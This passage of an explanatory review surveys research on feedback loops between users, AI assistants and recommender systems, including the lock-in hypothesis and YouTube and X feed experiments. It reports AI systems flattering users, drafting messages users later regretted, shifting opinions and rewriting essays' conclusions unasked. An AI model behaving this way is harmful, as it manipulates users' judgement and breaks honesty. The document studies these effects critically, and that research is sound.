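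The figures in the last column are uncertain because the study reports any group of more than 100 comparisons separately, and in a group that small, chance alone could shift the gap by ten points or more. The datasets also contain different conversations, so the raters may not account for the whole difference. Even if raters are right to prefer agreement with true claims, a reward model trained on many such choices may learn to favor agreement in general. Training would then enlarge agreement's small lead, as the previous section described.

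Averaging ratings can also hide users who want opposite things. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied about 3,600 Reddit posts and 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Many users found the flattery irritating, and some tested for it by proposing bad ideas to see whether ChatGPT would praise them. But people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirming answers. The researchers found the posts by searching for words related to flattery, so their sample can't show how common either view is. A reward model trained on everyone's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would average the two groups' preferences unless it could tell the groups apart, as the assistant in the 2% experiment did.

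### Ratings of conversations that weaken people's judgement

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for problems more serious than flattery. They used an automated tool designed to protect users' privacy to find conversations that could distort someone's view of reality, replace their moral judgement or take over decisions that should reflect their own values. In some, people repeatedly asked what to text a romantic partner and apparently sent the assistant's words unchanged. Severe risks were rare. The most common, that of distorting someone's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

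In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received a thumbs-up more often than average. Topic may explain part of the difference. These conversations were often about relationships and other personal matters, where people may give a thumbs-up more readily. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes scored the riskier answer higher, so it didn't reliably discourage such answers.

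Thumbs-up ratings fell below average when a conversation contained signs that someone had already acted against their own values or adopted a judgement that wasn't theirs. Some users had sent a message that Claude drafted and later told Claude they regretted it because it hadn't sounded like them. Someone who rates the draft before sending it can judge only how good it sounds. Most people who later regret a message probably never return to change the rating, so a company that trains on these ratings will mostly learn from first impressions.

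## Do users change with the assistant, and does the change reach the next model?

The ratings in the last section mostly record a single reaction. A feedback loop requires that using an assistant changes people, and that the data they then produce change the next model. Ignoring any direct copying of old answers, the feedback strength b in the one-line rule is the product of these two effects, so b is zero if either is missing. For example, if an extra point of warmth makes users want 0.8 points more, and the next model becomes warmer by half that amount, b is 0.4.

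Researchers have tested the first link in large randomised trials. The evidence for the second comes mostly from theory and simulation.

### Opinions shift, then mostly shift back

Some of the largest measured effects on opinion come from AI systems told to persuade. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people discuss a UK policy with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. Five to ten months later, 2,782 participants rated the policies again. Among them, the AI had initially moved agreement by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale, of which 1.9 remained. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

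Ordinary assistants don't usually try to persuade people, so a single everyday chat presumably changes views much less. But daily use could renew an effect before it fades. The most persuasive conversations contained the most checkable claims, whether or not the claims were accurate. An assistant that answers political questions at length might therefore shift views without being told to.

An assistant can also influence someone while helping them write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side. The assistant shifted both the opinions in their posts and their answers to a later survey.

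### People get used to the assistant they have

The most direct evidence that ratings adapt comes from a trial in which the model stayed the same. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to assigned versions of Llama-3.1-70B every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less *relationship-seeking*, meaning it joked, claimed feelings and showed interest in the user as a friend might.

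In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, out of 100, than the cold ones. By the twentieth session the gap had narrowed to 4 points, as ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by about 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. Helpfulness ratings hardly changed. A company that collected ratings only from new users would overestimate how much people keep enjoying this kind of warmth.

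If a company trains on enjoyment, this habituation should weaken the feedback loop, because longtime users reward extra warmth less. But other signals moved the opposite way. Participants' sadness about ending their conversations rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warm ones, though most of the rise came in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. Four weeks with a relationship-seeking model also made people more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. If a company trained on whether users come back, its users might therefore push the model increasingly towards warmth while enjoying it less.

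Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer models were more relationship-seeking, with scores rising by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. Training on user feedback could have caused that trend, but so could companies deciding that friendly assistants sell better.

An assistant doesn't have to adapt to each person to have such effects. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a model on five consecutive days. For one group the model remembered earlier sessions, for another it knew their answers to a survey, and for the third it had no personal information. How competent and useful participants found the model, and how close they felt to it, changed mainly with repeated use and much less with personalisation. All three groups talked to an AI every day, so the study can't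 show what would have happened without one. It also excluded anyone who missed a session, which removed the users most likely to have disliked the model.

Using an assistant may also change whom people turn to. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), sharing emotions with an AI just once made people more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. The researchers asked about this choice immediately afterwards, so the shift may not last. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports the effect named in its title after following 1,400 US adults for three weeks. If people who find friends more tiring bring more of their personal problems to an assistant, the next version will be trained on a different mix of questions.

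Something similar could happen with skills. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that people gave up sooner and did worse on their own after working with an AI, mainly if they had asked it for direct solutions. Participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for solutions may have been less persistent to begin with. If using the AI does spread the habit of asking for solutions, users would gradually ask for fewer hints and more answers.

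### Writing moves towards the model

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Of the 55 who could use a language model, 27 relied on it heavily. The share of essays that took no side was 69% higher among these heavy users than in the control group. The heavy users also said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice. Satisfaction ratings alone wouldn't have revealed these problems, because the heavy users were about as satisfied with their essays as the control group.

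Heavy users chose how much to use the model, and people without a firm view may have been more willing to let it write. A second test avoids this selection problem. Abdulhai and colleagues gave three models 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars and compared the models' revisions with the students' own. The students made small changes in various directions, while the models made larger changes that moved the essays in a common direction. The models sometimes reversed an essay's conclusion even when asked only to correct the grammar.

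Such shifts can occur even when the users are professionals. Abdulhai and colleagues took about 9,000 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and compared one review of each that a detector classed as human-written with one that it classed as AI-written. The AI reviews gave an average score of 4.43, against 4.13 for the human ones, though the abstract puts the gap at a full point. The AI reviews also commented more on reproducibility and less on clarity.

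These results concern text that a model helped to produce, and there is less evidence that people write differently after they stop using one. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) followed 61 students. When those who had used ChatGPT worked without it, their creative performance returned to its earlier level, but their ideas were still unusually alike 30 days later. The study was small, so that result needs repeating.

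Whether the writers themselves have changed, or only their text, matters less for training data. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people edited model-written drafts to sound more like themselves and felt that they had succeeded. The edited texts were still closer to the model's style than to the people's own unassisted writing, and less varied. If such texts were collected as human writing, they would dilute the reference data as described earlier.

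### A laboratory loop with one step missing

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) came close to testing both questions at once. Fifty people glanced at arrays of 12 faces and judged whether each array was on average more sad or more happy. Half the arrays were sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers labelled 65% of the arrays sad. New participants did the same task, but saw the classifier's answer after giving their own. Their own answers were "sad" for 50% of arrays before they saw any of the classifier's answers, and for 61% by the last block.

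The bias didn't grow when people took the classifier's place. The classifier had enlarged it because the labels were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained the classifier on accurate labels with a three-point bias, it reproduced that bias. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it called every array sad, because "sad" was always the slightly better guess. Training an assistant on a reward model can also enlarge a slight preference, as in the earlier sycophancy example.

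In this experiment, nobody retrained the classifier on the second group's answers. If they had, and each step had enlarged the bias as before, the bias would have at least doubled every round until the classifier called nearly everything sad. But this extrapolates from one round, and participants who worked alone tended to lose their initial bias with practice, so a slower loop might have given them time to recover.

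### When mutual trust locks in a belief

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that the full loop entrenches what people already believe. They define *lock-in* as a belief becoming dominant and persistent while its alternatives disappear. This lock-in works through confidence, unlike the lock-in by early advantage described earlier.

In their model, N agents estimate an unknown number, such as the true effect of a diet. One agent is the AI and the other N − 1 are users. Each user takes a noisy measurement every round and holds a belief with two parts, a best guess and a confidence. The users don't talk to one another, but they tell the AI their beliefs, and it combines them and reports the result back. The AI counts each user's confidence at a fraction λ₁ of its stated value, and users count the AI's at a fraction λ₂. Leaving out any evidence the AI gathers itself,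 the updates are

user's confidence = confidence from own measurements + λ₂ × AI's last confidence

AI's confidence = (N − 1) × λ₁ × users' last confidence

The agents average their guesses in proportion to these confidences. They mistakenly treat each other's beliefs as independent evidence. A user who hears the AI agree becomes more confident, unaware that the AI got part of its view from that user. The AI then learns this extra confidence and passes it on again.

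Substituting the second line into the first shows that a user's old confidence returns two steps later, multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this factor is below 1, the returned confidence fades and genuine measurements accumulate, so everyone's belief converges to the truth. Qiu and colleagues prove that this also happens when the factor is exactly 1. If it is above 1, the returned confidence grows exponentially, while each new measurement adds only a fixed amount. The first few measurements then determine the belief, and with probability 1 the agents fail to reach the truth.

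The threshold looks easy to cross. With one AI and 100 users, λ₁λ₂ only has to exceed 0.01, which happens if each side counts the other's confidence at more than a tenth of its stated value.

But much depends on how trust changes with the number of users. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group. If the AI did the same and divided a total trust of 1 equally among its users, λ₁ would be 0.01 in this example. Lock-in would then require λ₂ to be above 1, which means users would have to trust the AI more than themselves, and adding users wouldn't make lock-in easier. A real assistant has no single number for λ₁, and nobody has measured an equivalent.

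The theorem also doesn't establish how false the final belief is. If only the 100 users take measurements and their errors are independent, the locked-in value is an average that weights every user equally, so its typical error is at most a tenth of one user's. The larger danger is that the group becomes unable to learn. If the true value changed after a thousand rounds, new measurements would barely change a belief that everyone held with very high confidence.

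Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and knowledge the AI gets from elsewhere work against lock-in. Both would act like a stable signal if users and the AI still gave them enough weight.

### A hundred simulated believers

To see whether beliefs expressed in words behave similarly, Qiu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model, to simulate 100 people. Each simulated person, or agent, held a view on a topic from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, an "authority" played by the same model read all the agents' views and broadcast a combined statement. The agents treated the authority as an expert and updated their views according to the level of trust set in their instructions.

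Another model scored every view from 0 to 1. On all four topics, the agents' views became less varied and ended up near 0.1 or 0.9. One topic was whether history will judge the US judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg harshly for not retiring. Views on it started out in two camps, with an average near 0.5, and had gathered around 0.9 after 200 rounds.

The trust model can explain why the agents came to agree, but not why they agreed on an extreme. It only averages beliefs, so a balanced group should end up near the middle. Something else must have moved the agents towards an extreme, perhaps a bias in the language model that played every role. A run in which the authority never saw the agents' views would help separate the effect of such a bias from that of the feedback loop. The agents also received no new evidence, and no model was retrained, since all the changes were in the text the agents read.

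### What WildChat users typed

Qiu and colleagues then looked for lock-in among real users, in 837,989 conversations from WildChat. About 167,000 people had these conversations over a year on a website that gave access to OpenAI's models. The researchers removed nearly 98,000 conversations that looked automated and used a language model to extract concepts from the rest. They sorted more than five million concepts into a tree that groups narrow topics under broader ones. Their main tests use the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

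Their main measure, *lineage diversity*, takes two random concepts from users' messages and finds the smallest branch that contains both. "Baptism" and "communion" might share a small branch, while "baptism" and "gun control" might share only a very large one. If H is the typical size of that branch (the harmonic mean over many pairs) and T is the size of the whole tree, then

diversity = log H / log T

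The result is 1 if all the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, the result is 0.5 if the concepts typically share a branch of a thousand.

If the loop narrows people's ideas, diversity should fall over time. On the main measure, which covers only value-laden concepts, diversity fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users, and both changes were statistically significant. When the researchers included all concepts, diversity fell for both models. Specialised work might have moved from one model to the other, but Qiu and colleagues doubt this explains the difference in value-laden topics.

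Their second test uses a *regression kink design*, which checks whether a trend changes slope at a known date, in this case the date on which the website switched to a new version of the same model. For example, diversity might fall by 0.001 a month before a switch and by 0.003 a month after it. Most other influences, such as a growing audience, change gradually, so they shouldn't change the slope on that particular day. The slope turned downwards at all three switches with enough data, although other measures of diversity gave less consistent results for one of them.

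The mix of people using the site may also have changed after a switch. Qiu and colleagues therefore followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for each user's identity, language and length of use. The estimated effect of version changes was negative on all six measures, but only two estimates were statistically significant. The p-value was 0.07 for the main measure and 0.98 for another. All six measures use the same conversations, so their agreement in sign is weaker evidence than agreement across six separate studies would be.

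Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. In a kink design, any other sudden change around the same date can look like an effect of the new version.

Even a perfectly clean kink would be better evidence that a model affects its users than that changed users affect the next model. A new version can write differently, refuse different requests and handle longer texts. Any of these could change what people type, whether or not OpenAI trained that version on users' recent messages. Qiu and colleagues assume that each update learned from new human data, but they couldn't observe what data went into it.

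### When underserved users supply less data

Users can also affect the next model by leaving. *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) simulates this with a *self-consuming performative loop*, in which each version's answers become training data for the next, and each version's performance determines which groups of users keep supplying prompts.

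In the main experiments, the researchers shrank a disadvantaged group's share by a fixed amount each round instead of letting the model's performance determine it. In one task, models continued news articles. The first training set had 3,000 left-leaning and 2,000 right-leaning articles, and the left-leaning share then fell. The researchers used a classifier to measure how often the model gave right-leaning continuations to a balanced set of test articles. An unbiased model should do so about 50% of the time.

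Wang and colleagues compared *full retraining*, which starts from the same base model every round, with *incremental fine-tuning*, which continues from the previous version. The table gives the right-leaning share for Llama-3.1-8B after three rounds, from a starting share of 55.9%.

| Training data, with a shrinking left-leaning share | Full retraining | Incremental fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Real articles | 60.9% | 59.8% |
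| The model's own continuations | 64.9% | 71.4% |

With real articles, losing left-leaning data raised the bias by 4 or 5 points. Training on the model's own text raised it by 9 points under full retraining and almost 16 under incremental fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues suggest that incremental fine-tuning does worse because both the starting model and the data it wrote carry the bias. Full retraining removes the first source. In smaller models, they also compared a shrinking group with a loop that reused the same prompts. Shrinkage clearly made the bias grow faster under incremental fine-tuning, but made little difference on the news task under full retraining.

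In a mathematics task, hard problems were treated as the disadvantaged group. The accuracy gap between easy and hard problems narrowed as the loop continued, but overall accuracy also fell, so the apparent gain in fairness came with a worse model. Keeping the original data and the data from every later round slowed both the loss of accuracy and the growth of political bias, but didn't reverse the bias.

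These experiments show that a training procedure can pass on a change in who supplies the data, and can add a larger bias of its own. They can't show how quickly real users would leave, because no users took part.

### An experiment that joins both links

To test whether an assistant changes its users and whether that change reaches the next model, a company could randomly assign users to two versions of its assistant that differ in one harmless trait, such as answer length. After several months, both groups would rate the same set of answers, none of them written by either version. The company would then train two new models from the same starting point, one on each group's ratings.

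Random assignment is needed because people's preferences also change without an assistant. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, models trained on one group's earlier moral judgements became progressively less accurate at predicting its later ones in three of four tests. Everyone should also judge the same answers, because a causal test must separate exposure from changes in the tasks, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes. The paper predicts that raters come to prefer validating answers the longer they are exposed to validating content. If both groups judge identical answers and the two new models still differ by more than chance allows, the difference must come from what the old versions did to the raters.

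Suppose the original versions averaged 300 and 200 words per answer, and the new models averaged 260 and 240. Differences in how people rate would then have carried over 20 words of the original 100-word gap, making this part of b equal to 0.2. A second pair of models, trained on each group's everyday questions and reactions, would add the effects of changed requests and copied style. The company would also have to ask people who had stopped using the assistant to rate the answers, or it would miss those who left because of the longer or shorter version.

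To see whether the change persists, the company would give the new models to fresh groups of users and repeat the process. Qiu and colleagues think AI companies are best placed to run such randomised trials, but suggest outsiders could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. Outsiders couldn't retrain ChatGPT on the results, but they could train a small open model on each group's ratings and compare the two models.

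## What do studies of recommender systems show about such loops?

Researchers' models of these loops in recommender systems seem to conflict with their experiments. In most of the models, people's interests narrow or become extreme. In most of the experiments, changing what a platform recommends changes what people watch but has little effect on what they believe.

### Interest that grows with each click

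In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) first study how repeated exposure changes one person's interest in one item, without a recommender. They assume that a click raises interest by a small step and that ignoring the item lowers it by the same step. The more interested people are, the more likely they are to click. Someone indifferent to cooking videos starts with an even chance of clicking on one, but a few chance clicks early on make the next click more likely. Interest eventually grows without limit in one direction or the other, so two people who start with the same taste can end up at opposite extremes.

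A version without chance uses the rule

interest(t+1) = c + (1 + k)·interest(t)

where c is a constant push and k is the effect of existing interest. This is the one-line warmth rule again, with a feedback strength b of 1 + k. If c is 0 and k is 0.05, an interest of 1 grows to 11.5 after 50 showings. If k is −0.05, as it might be for someone who gets bored, the same interest falls to 0.08. Interest settles whenever k is between −2 and 0, which is the familiar condition that b lies between −1 and 1. The prediction of runaway interest therefore depends on the value of k, which Jiang and colleagues assume and don't measure.

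Another proof covers far more cases. If chance can always push interest further from the middle, interest will eventually exceed any given level. This is weaker than it sounds, because it applies even to an interest that nearly always returns to normal. Given unlimited time, a long enough run of chance pushes in one direction is certain to carry that interest past the level too.

In this model, the recommender mainly affects how fast interests change. Jiang and colleagues simulated recommenders that showed five items at a time from a catalogue of 100. Every recommender that favoured items the user liked soon narrowed both its recommendations and the user's strongest interests to five items. Random recommendations also pushed interests towards extremes, but much more slowly. With a fixed catalogue, the recommender has to keep showing some item indefinitely. If the catalogue grows steadily,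 a recommender can limit how often it shows each item, and interests need not keep becoming more extreme.

### A user who is always a step ahead

Jiang and colleagues treat each item separately, so liking one cooking video has no effect on interest in the next. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues object in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021) that real recommenders generalise from one item to similar ones. Their recommender describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers and combines the two lists into a score s. It estimates the probability that the user will like the item as 1/(1 + e^−s) and shows high-scoring items more often.

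They assume that the user likes a positive-scoring item slightly more than the recommender predicts, and a negative-scoring item slightly less. For a positive score, the extra chance of liking the item is

g × (1 − predicted chance) × 2.33·s·e^(−s²)

where g, between 0 and 1, is how easily the user is swayed. With g = 0.5, an item with a predicted chance of 62% has an actual chance of 79%. If the recommender then raises its prediction to 79%, the actual chance rises to 85%, then to 86% and 87% in the next two rounds. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, if the items are varied enough, the only fixed point is a user description with no preferences at all. From any other starting point, the recommender's picture of the user becomes more extreme every round.

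The assumption nearly guarantees the conclusion, because the user's taste is always a step ahead of the recommender's estimate and nothing pulls it back to where it started. In Hardt's terms, there is no stable signal and the feedback strength is above 1. But the growth slows so much that a weak opposing force would stop it. In the example with g = 0.5, if the log-odds of liking the item also moved 3% of the way back towards indifference each round, the chance of liking it would settle at about 87.5%.

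In simulations that started from real film and song ratings, the recommender increasingly concentrated on items close to the user's initial taste. Another simulation included objectionable content and a user with some interest in it. Even when this content made up only 0.1% of the catalogue, its share of the recommendations kept rising. The recommender reached it through borderline items, which resembled both the user's initial taste and the objectionable content.

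### A mild liking is enough

*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) represents a person's taste and each item as arrows of equal length. The person's *affinity* for an item is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Each recommendation pushes the person's taste towards the item if the affinity is positive and away from it if negative. The push is larger the further the affinity is from 0.

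If a recommender keeps showing the same item, each showing divides 1/affinity² − 1 by (1 + η)², where η is the step size. With η = 0.1, someone who starts with a slight affinity of 0.2 reaches 0.81 after 20 showings and 0.99 after 40. Someone who starts at −0.2 comes to dislike the item just as strongly.

Getting high ratings is therefore almost trivial in this model. Any item that a person mildly likes will eventually earn close to the top rating, so a poor first choice lowers the total of all ratings by only a limited amount.

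With personalised recommendations, people whose tastes lie near the same item all end up with tastes that match it, which Dean and Morgenstern call *mode collapse*. In earlier work with the same rule, everyone saw the same content, and the population almost surely split into two opposite camps, even if the content was random.

Drift can be avoided in this model too. If the recommender alternates at random between two items on either side of someone's taste, their pulls can cancel out. If both are shown equally often, this works when each item is less than 45 degrees from the person's taste. The proof also requires that people become less impressionable over time, because otherwise their taste never quite settles. The recommender must also know the original taste, or infer it from reactions that its own recommendations are changing. Dean and Morgenstern note that boredom would reverse the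 rule, since people would turn away from what they had seen too often.

### Narrowing without any change in taste

People's behaviour can narrow even if their tastes don't change. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users with fixed tastes. At each step, ten new items appeared and each user picked one item, based on how much they expected to enjoy it and how high it was ranked. Users were equally likely to pick the first- or second-ranked item only if they expected to enjoy the second about 1.7 times as much.

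The researchers compared training the recommender once with retraining it at every step on all the choices so far. They measured the similarity of two users' choices as the number of items both had picked divided by the number either had picked. After a single round of training, similar users' choices became slightly more alike than under ideal recommendations, but the difference then faded. With repeated retraining, users' choices became more alike than under ideal recommendations for every recommender except the random one. The effect grew with each cycle, and users didn't enjoy the items more as a result.

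The cause is that people pick an item partly because it is near the top, but retraining treats the choice as evidence that they like it. The users who enjoyed their choices least generally made choices most like those of their closest match. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with unusual tastes may suffer most. In a preliminary test, the researchers tried to correct for the recommender's influence by weighting choices differently in training. Users' choices became less alike, and users enjoyed them more.

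Some evidence of narrowing comes from MovieLens, a real film recommendation site. According to Jiang and colleagues, a 2014 analysis by Nguyen and colleagues found that both the films the site recommended and the films people watched and rated became less diverse over time. But people might settle into favourite genres without a recommender, so this trend doesn't establish what caused the narrowing.

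### What the recommender does to real viewing

Kalimeris and colleagues tested one consequence of their model on Facebook's video recommender. They selected users for whom videos with borderline nudity had made up over 25% of what they saw in a week. The researchers cut those videos' scores by 90% for half of these users. The test lasted three weeks and had about 37,000 users in each group. The treated users saw less and less of this content, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

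The rise in interaction is good evidence that the recommender had been showing these people too much of the content, even if the only goal was engagement, but weaker evidence that their tastes had drifted. If they had come to want the content as strongly as the model predicts, they might have interacted less once it became scarce. Boredom, or the mistaken inferences in Chaney and colleagues' simulation, would explain the rise at least as well.

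To separate a recommender's influence from its users' preferences, researchers need to know what people would have watched without it. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used automated accounts, or bots, to estimate this. They selected 125 real viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans. Many of the 125 came from people who watched a lot of far-right content. Four bots first watched the same 60 videos from a person's history. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in that history, while the others picked from YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always taking the top suggestion.

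The bots that followed the recommendations watched less partisan content than the bot that copied the person. The difference was small for people who watched centrist news and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right viewing history switched to moderate videos. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 to 40 moderate videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

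These results are evidence against the idea that YouTube's recommender, as it worked in early 2023, pushed the average viewer to extremes. They are weaker evidence about whether it had shaped people's tastes earlier. The copied histories came from people who had used YouTube's recommendations for years, so their preferences, as the study defines them, may include tastes they acquired there. The bots also had no tastes that could change. Hosseinmardi and colleagues add that YouTube had altered its recommender in 2019, and that their bots went through months of viewing in two or three days.

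### What slanted recommendations do to opinions

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments on how such systems affect people. The experiments used a copy of YouTube's interface and had 8,883 participants in total, and they covered gun control and the minimum wage. In the first three, each participant watched a starting video and then chose up to four more, each from a set of four recommendations. In the balanced condition, two recommendations agreed with the last video and two opposed it. In the slanted condition, three agreed and one opposed it.

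The slant changed what people watched. Liberals in the slanted condition chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than liberals in the balanced condition, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. Their opinions hardly changed. The few significant shifts were 0.03 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they appeared in only one of these three experiments. The fourth experiment assigned some people a sequence of increasingly extreme videos. Across all four, Liu and colleagues found no substantial effect on political attitudes.

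The sessions averaged 23 minutes, far longer than in most persuasion experiments, but the two conditions differed little. Over four choices, a shift of 6 to 12 percentage points changes less than half a video per person. The videos themselves could persuade people. Among moderates, starting with a liberal or a conservative video produced differences in opinion two or three times as large as the smallest effect of the slant that the experiments could reliably detect. Liu and colleagues don't rule out effects from years of viewing or on small groups of vulnerable people.

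### Switching a feed on is not the reverse of switching it off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect from a seven-week experiment that randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased users' engagement and moved their political opinions to the right. These users became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important. Neither their party allegiance nor their hostility towards the other side changed detectably.

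Switching the algorithm off for people who had been using it had little effect. One reason is that the algorithm had promoted posts by conservative activists, and some users had started to follow those accounts. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues found that people kept following the accounts after the algorithm was switched off, so they continued to see the posts. People in the two experiments had previously used different feeds, which may explain part of the difference.

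The result could also explain some earlier null results. In 2020, for example, researchers reduced how many reshared posts Facebook users saw and found no effect on polarised opinions, according to the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025). Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* notes that such experiments couldn't determine whether people's first exposure to the algorithm had already changed them. Removing a recommender doesn't necessarily undo its effects on users, as in Brown and colleagues' models of users with memory.

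Other recent experiments found that ranking can affect polarisation. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) compared five alternative rankings with platforms' own rankings in a field experiment with 9,386 social media users, and found that the alternatives reduced polarisation. In a smaller laboratory experiment, *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) found that combining rewards for engagement with personalised ranking divided audiences further and increased the consumption of extreme content.

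### Users who click to steer the recommender

Most of these models treat a click as a sign of interest, but people also use clicks to influence what they see next. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and analysed how 657 people used it in two five-minute sessions. The player chose all the songs at random, so any difference between groups had to come from what the researchers told them.

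Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm relied particularly on likes and dislikes, and others that it relied particularly on listening time. The first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, and the second group 6.4. The researchers had also told half the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end. These people gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the rest and skipped 3 more songs within the first five seconds. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to train the algorithm faster.

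In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they did such things on real platforms. Some ignored content they liked because they feared getting too much of it, and others kept separate accounts for different moods. A recommender that treated ignored content as disliked would be wrong about their taste. Cen and colleagues warn that data gathered under one algorithm may not show how the same people would behave under another. In this form of adaptation, users change their feedback while their tastes stay the same.

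### Why the models and the experiments disagree

Most of the experiments measured either how people respond to recommendations or how recommendations change with people's behavior, and kept the other fixed or nearly fixed.

| Study | What the researchers changed | Duration | How recommendations responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues | What bots watched | 120 videos in the main experiment | They adapted to each bot, but bots have no tastes to change |
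| Liu and colleagues | The slant of the recommendations | About 23 minutes | They followed the last video by a fixed rule |
| Cen and colleagues | What people believed about the algorithm | Ten minutes | They didn't respond, because the songs were random |
| Kalimeris and colleagues, on Facebook | The scores of one kind of video | Three weeks | The live system was running |
| Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues | The type of feed | Seven weeks | The live system was running |

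Even the last two studies presumably had too few participants to change what the platform's shared model learned. They could therefore detect how a feed adapts to one person, but not what happens when a whole population changes and the company retrains on its behaviour. Effects that arise between users are also hard to detect in surveys of individuals. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that a chronological feed would consistently reduce the separation of a debate into camps, even though the experiment on X found no change in individuals' hostility towards the other side.

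Short experiments also can't distinguish a slow drift from a small effect that soon levels off. Suppose each week of recommendations moves someone's taste 1% of the remaining way towards the recommended content. The total shift is 3% after three weeks and 65% after two years. If a tenth of the accumulated shift also fades every week, the total is 2.7% after three weeks, which an ordinary experiment couldn't distinguish from 3%, but it levels off at about 9%. Most of the models leave out this fading, and most of the experiments are too short to measure it.

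Real users can also escape the loop by searching for what they want, following links from other sites, or getting bored and leaving. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite evidence that what people watch on YouTube closely matches what they read elsewhere, and that when the right-wing network Parler shut down, its users found similar content on other sites. In the one-line rule, an outside source of information adds to the stable signal, while boredom makes the feedback strength smaller or negative.

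The two kinds of research seem to disagree partly because they measure different things. The models describe what people click on and enjoy, whereas most of the experiments measured political views. Liu and colleagues did find the change in viewing that one would expect from the models, but people can watch more of one side's videos without coming to agree with that side. A taste for cooking videos is also probably easier to change than a view on gun control.

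### What carries over to assistants

None of these studies tested an assistant, so applying them to one takes some inference. Chaney and colleagues' result probably applies best to assistants, because it doesn't require tastes to change. Like a recommender, an assistant learns from reactions to its own output, but it usually gives one answer instead of a list. Users can't reward an answer they never saw, and they may approve of the one they got because they saw no alternative. In the simulation, the recommender that showed everyone the same popular items made users' choices most alike overall. An assistant is somewhat like that recommender because it uses the same weights for everyone, although its answers still depend on each person's question.

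Findings about individual rabbit holes apply less well to assistants. In Kalimeris and colleagues' model, a user's growing taste for one kind of content affects only that user's recommendations. An assistant's weights are shared across users, so one person's drift barely changes them. Stored memories or cues about the user can restore the individual loop, as in Williams and colleagues' 2% experiment.

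Using the same tone with everyone, such as a chatty one, most closely resembles the case in Dean and Morgenstern's work where everyone sees the same content. Under their rule, people who mildly liked the tone would come to love it, and people who mildly disliked it would come to hate it. The second group would probably leave, and the split wouldn't show in the ratings of those who stayed. Boredom could prevent the split, and people did tire of the friendlier versions in Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial.

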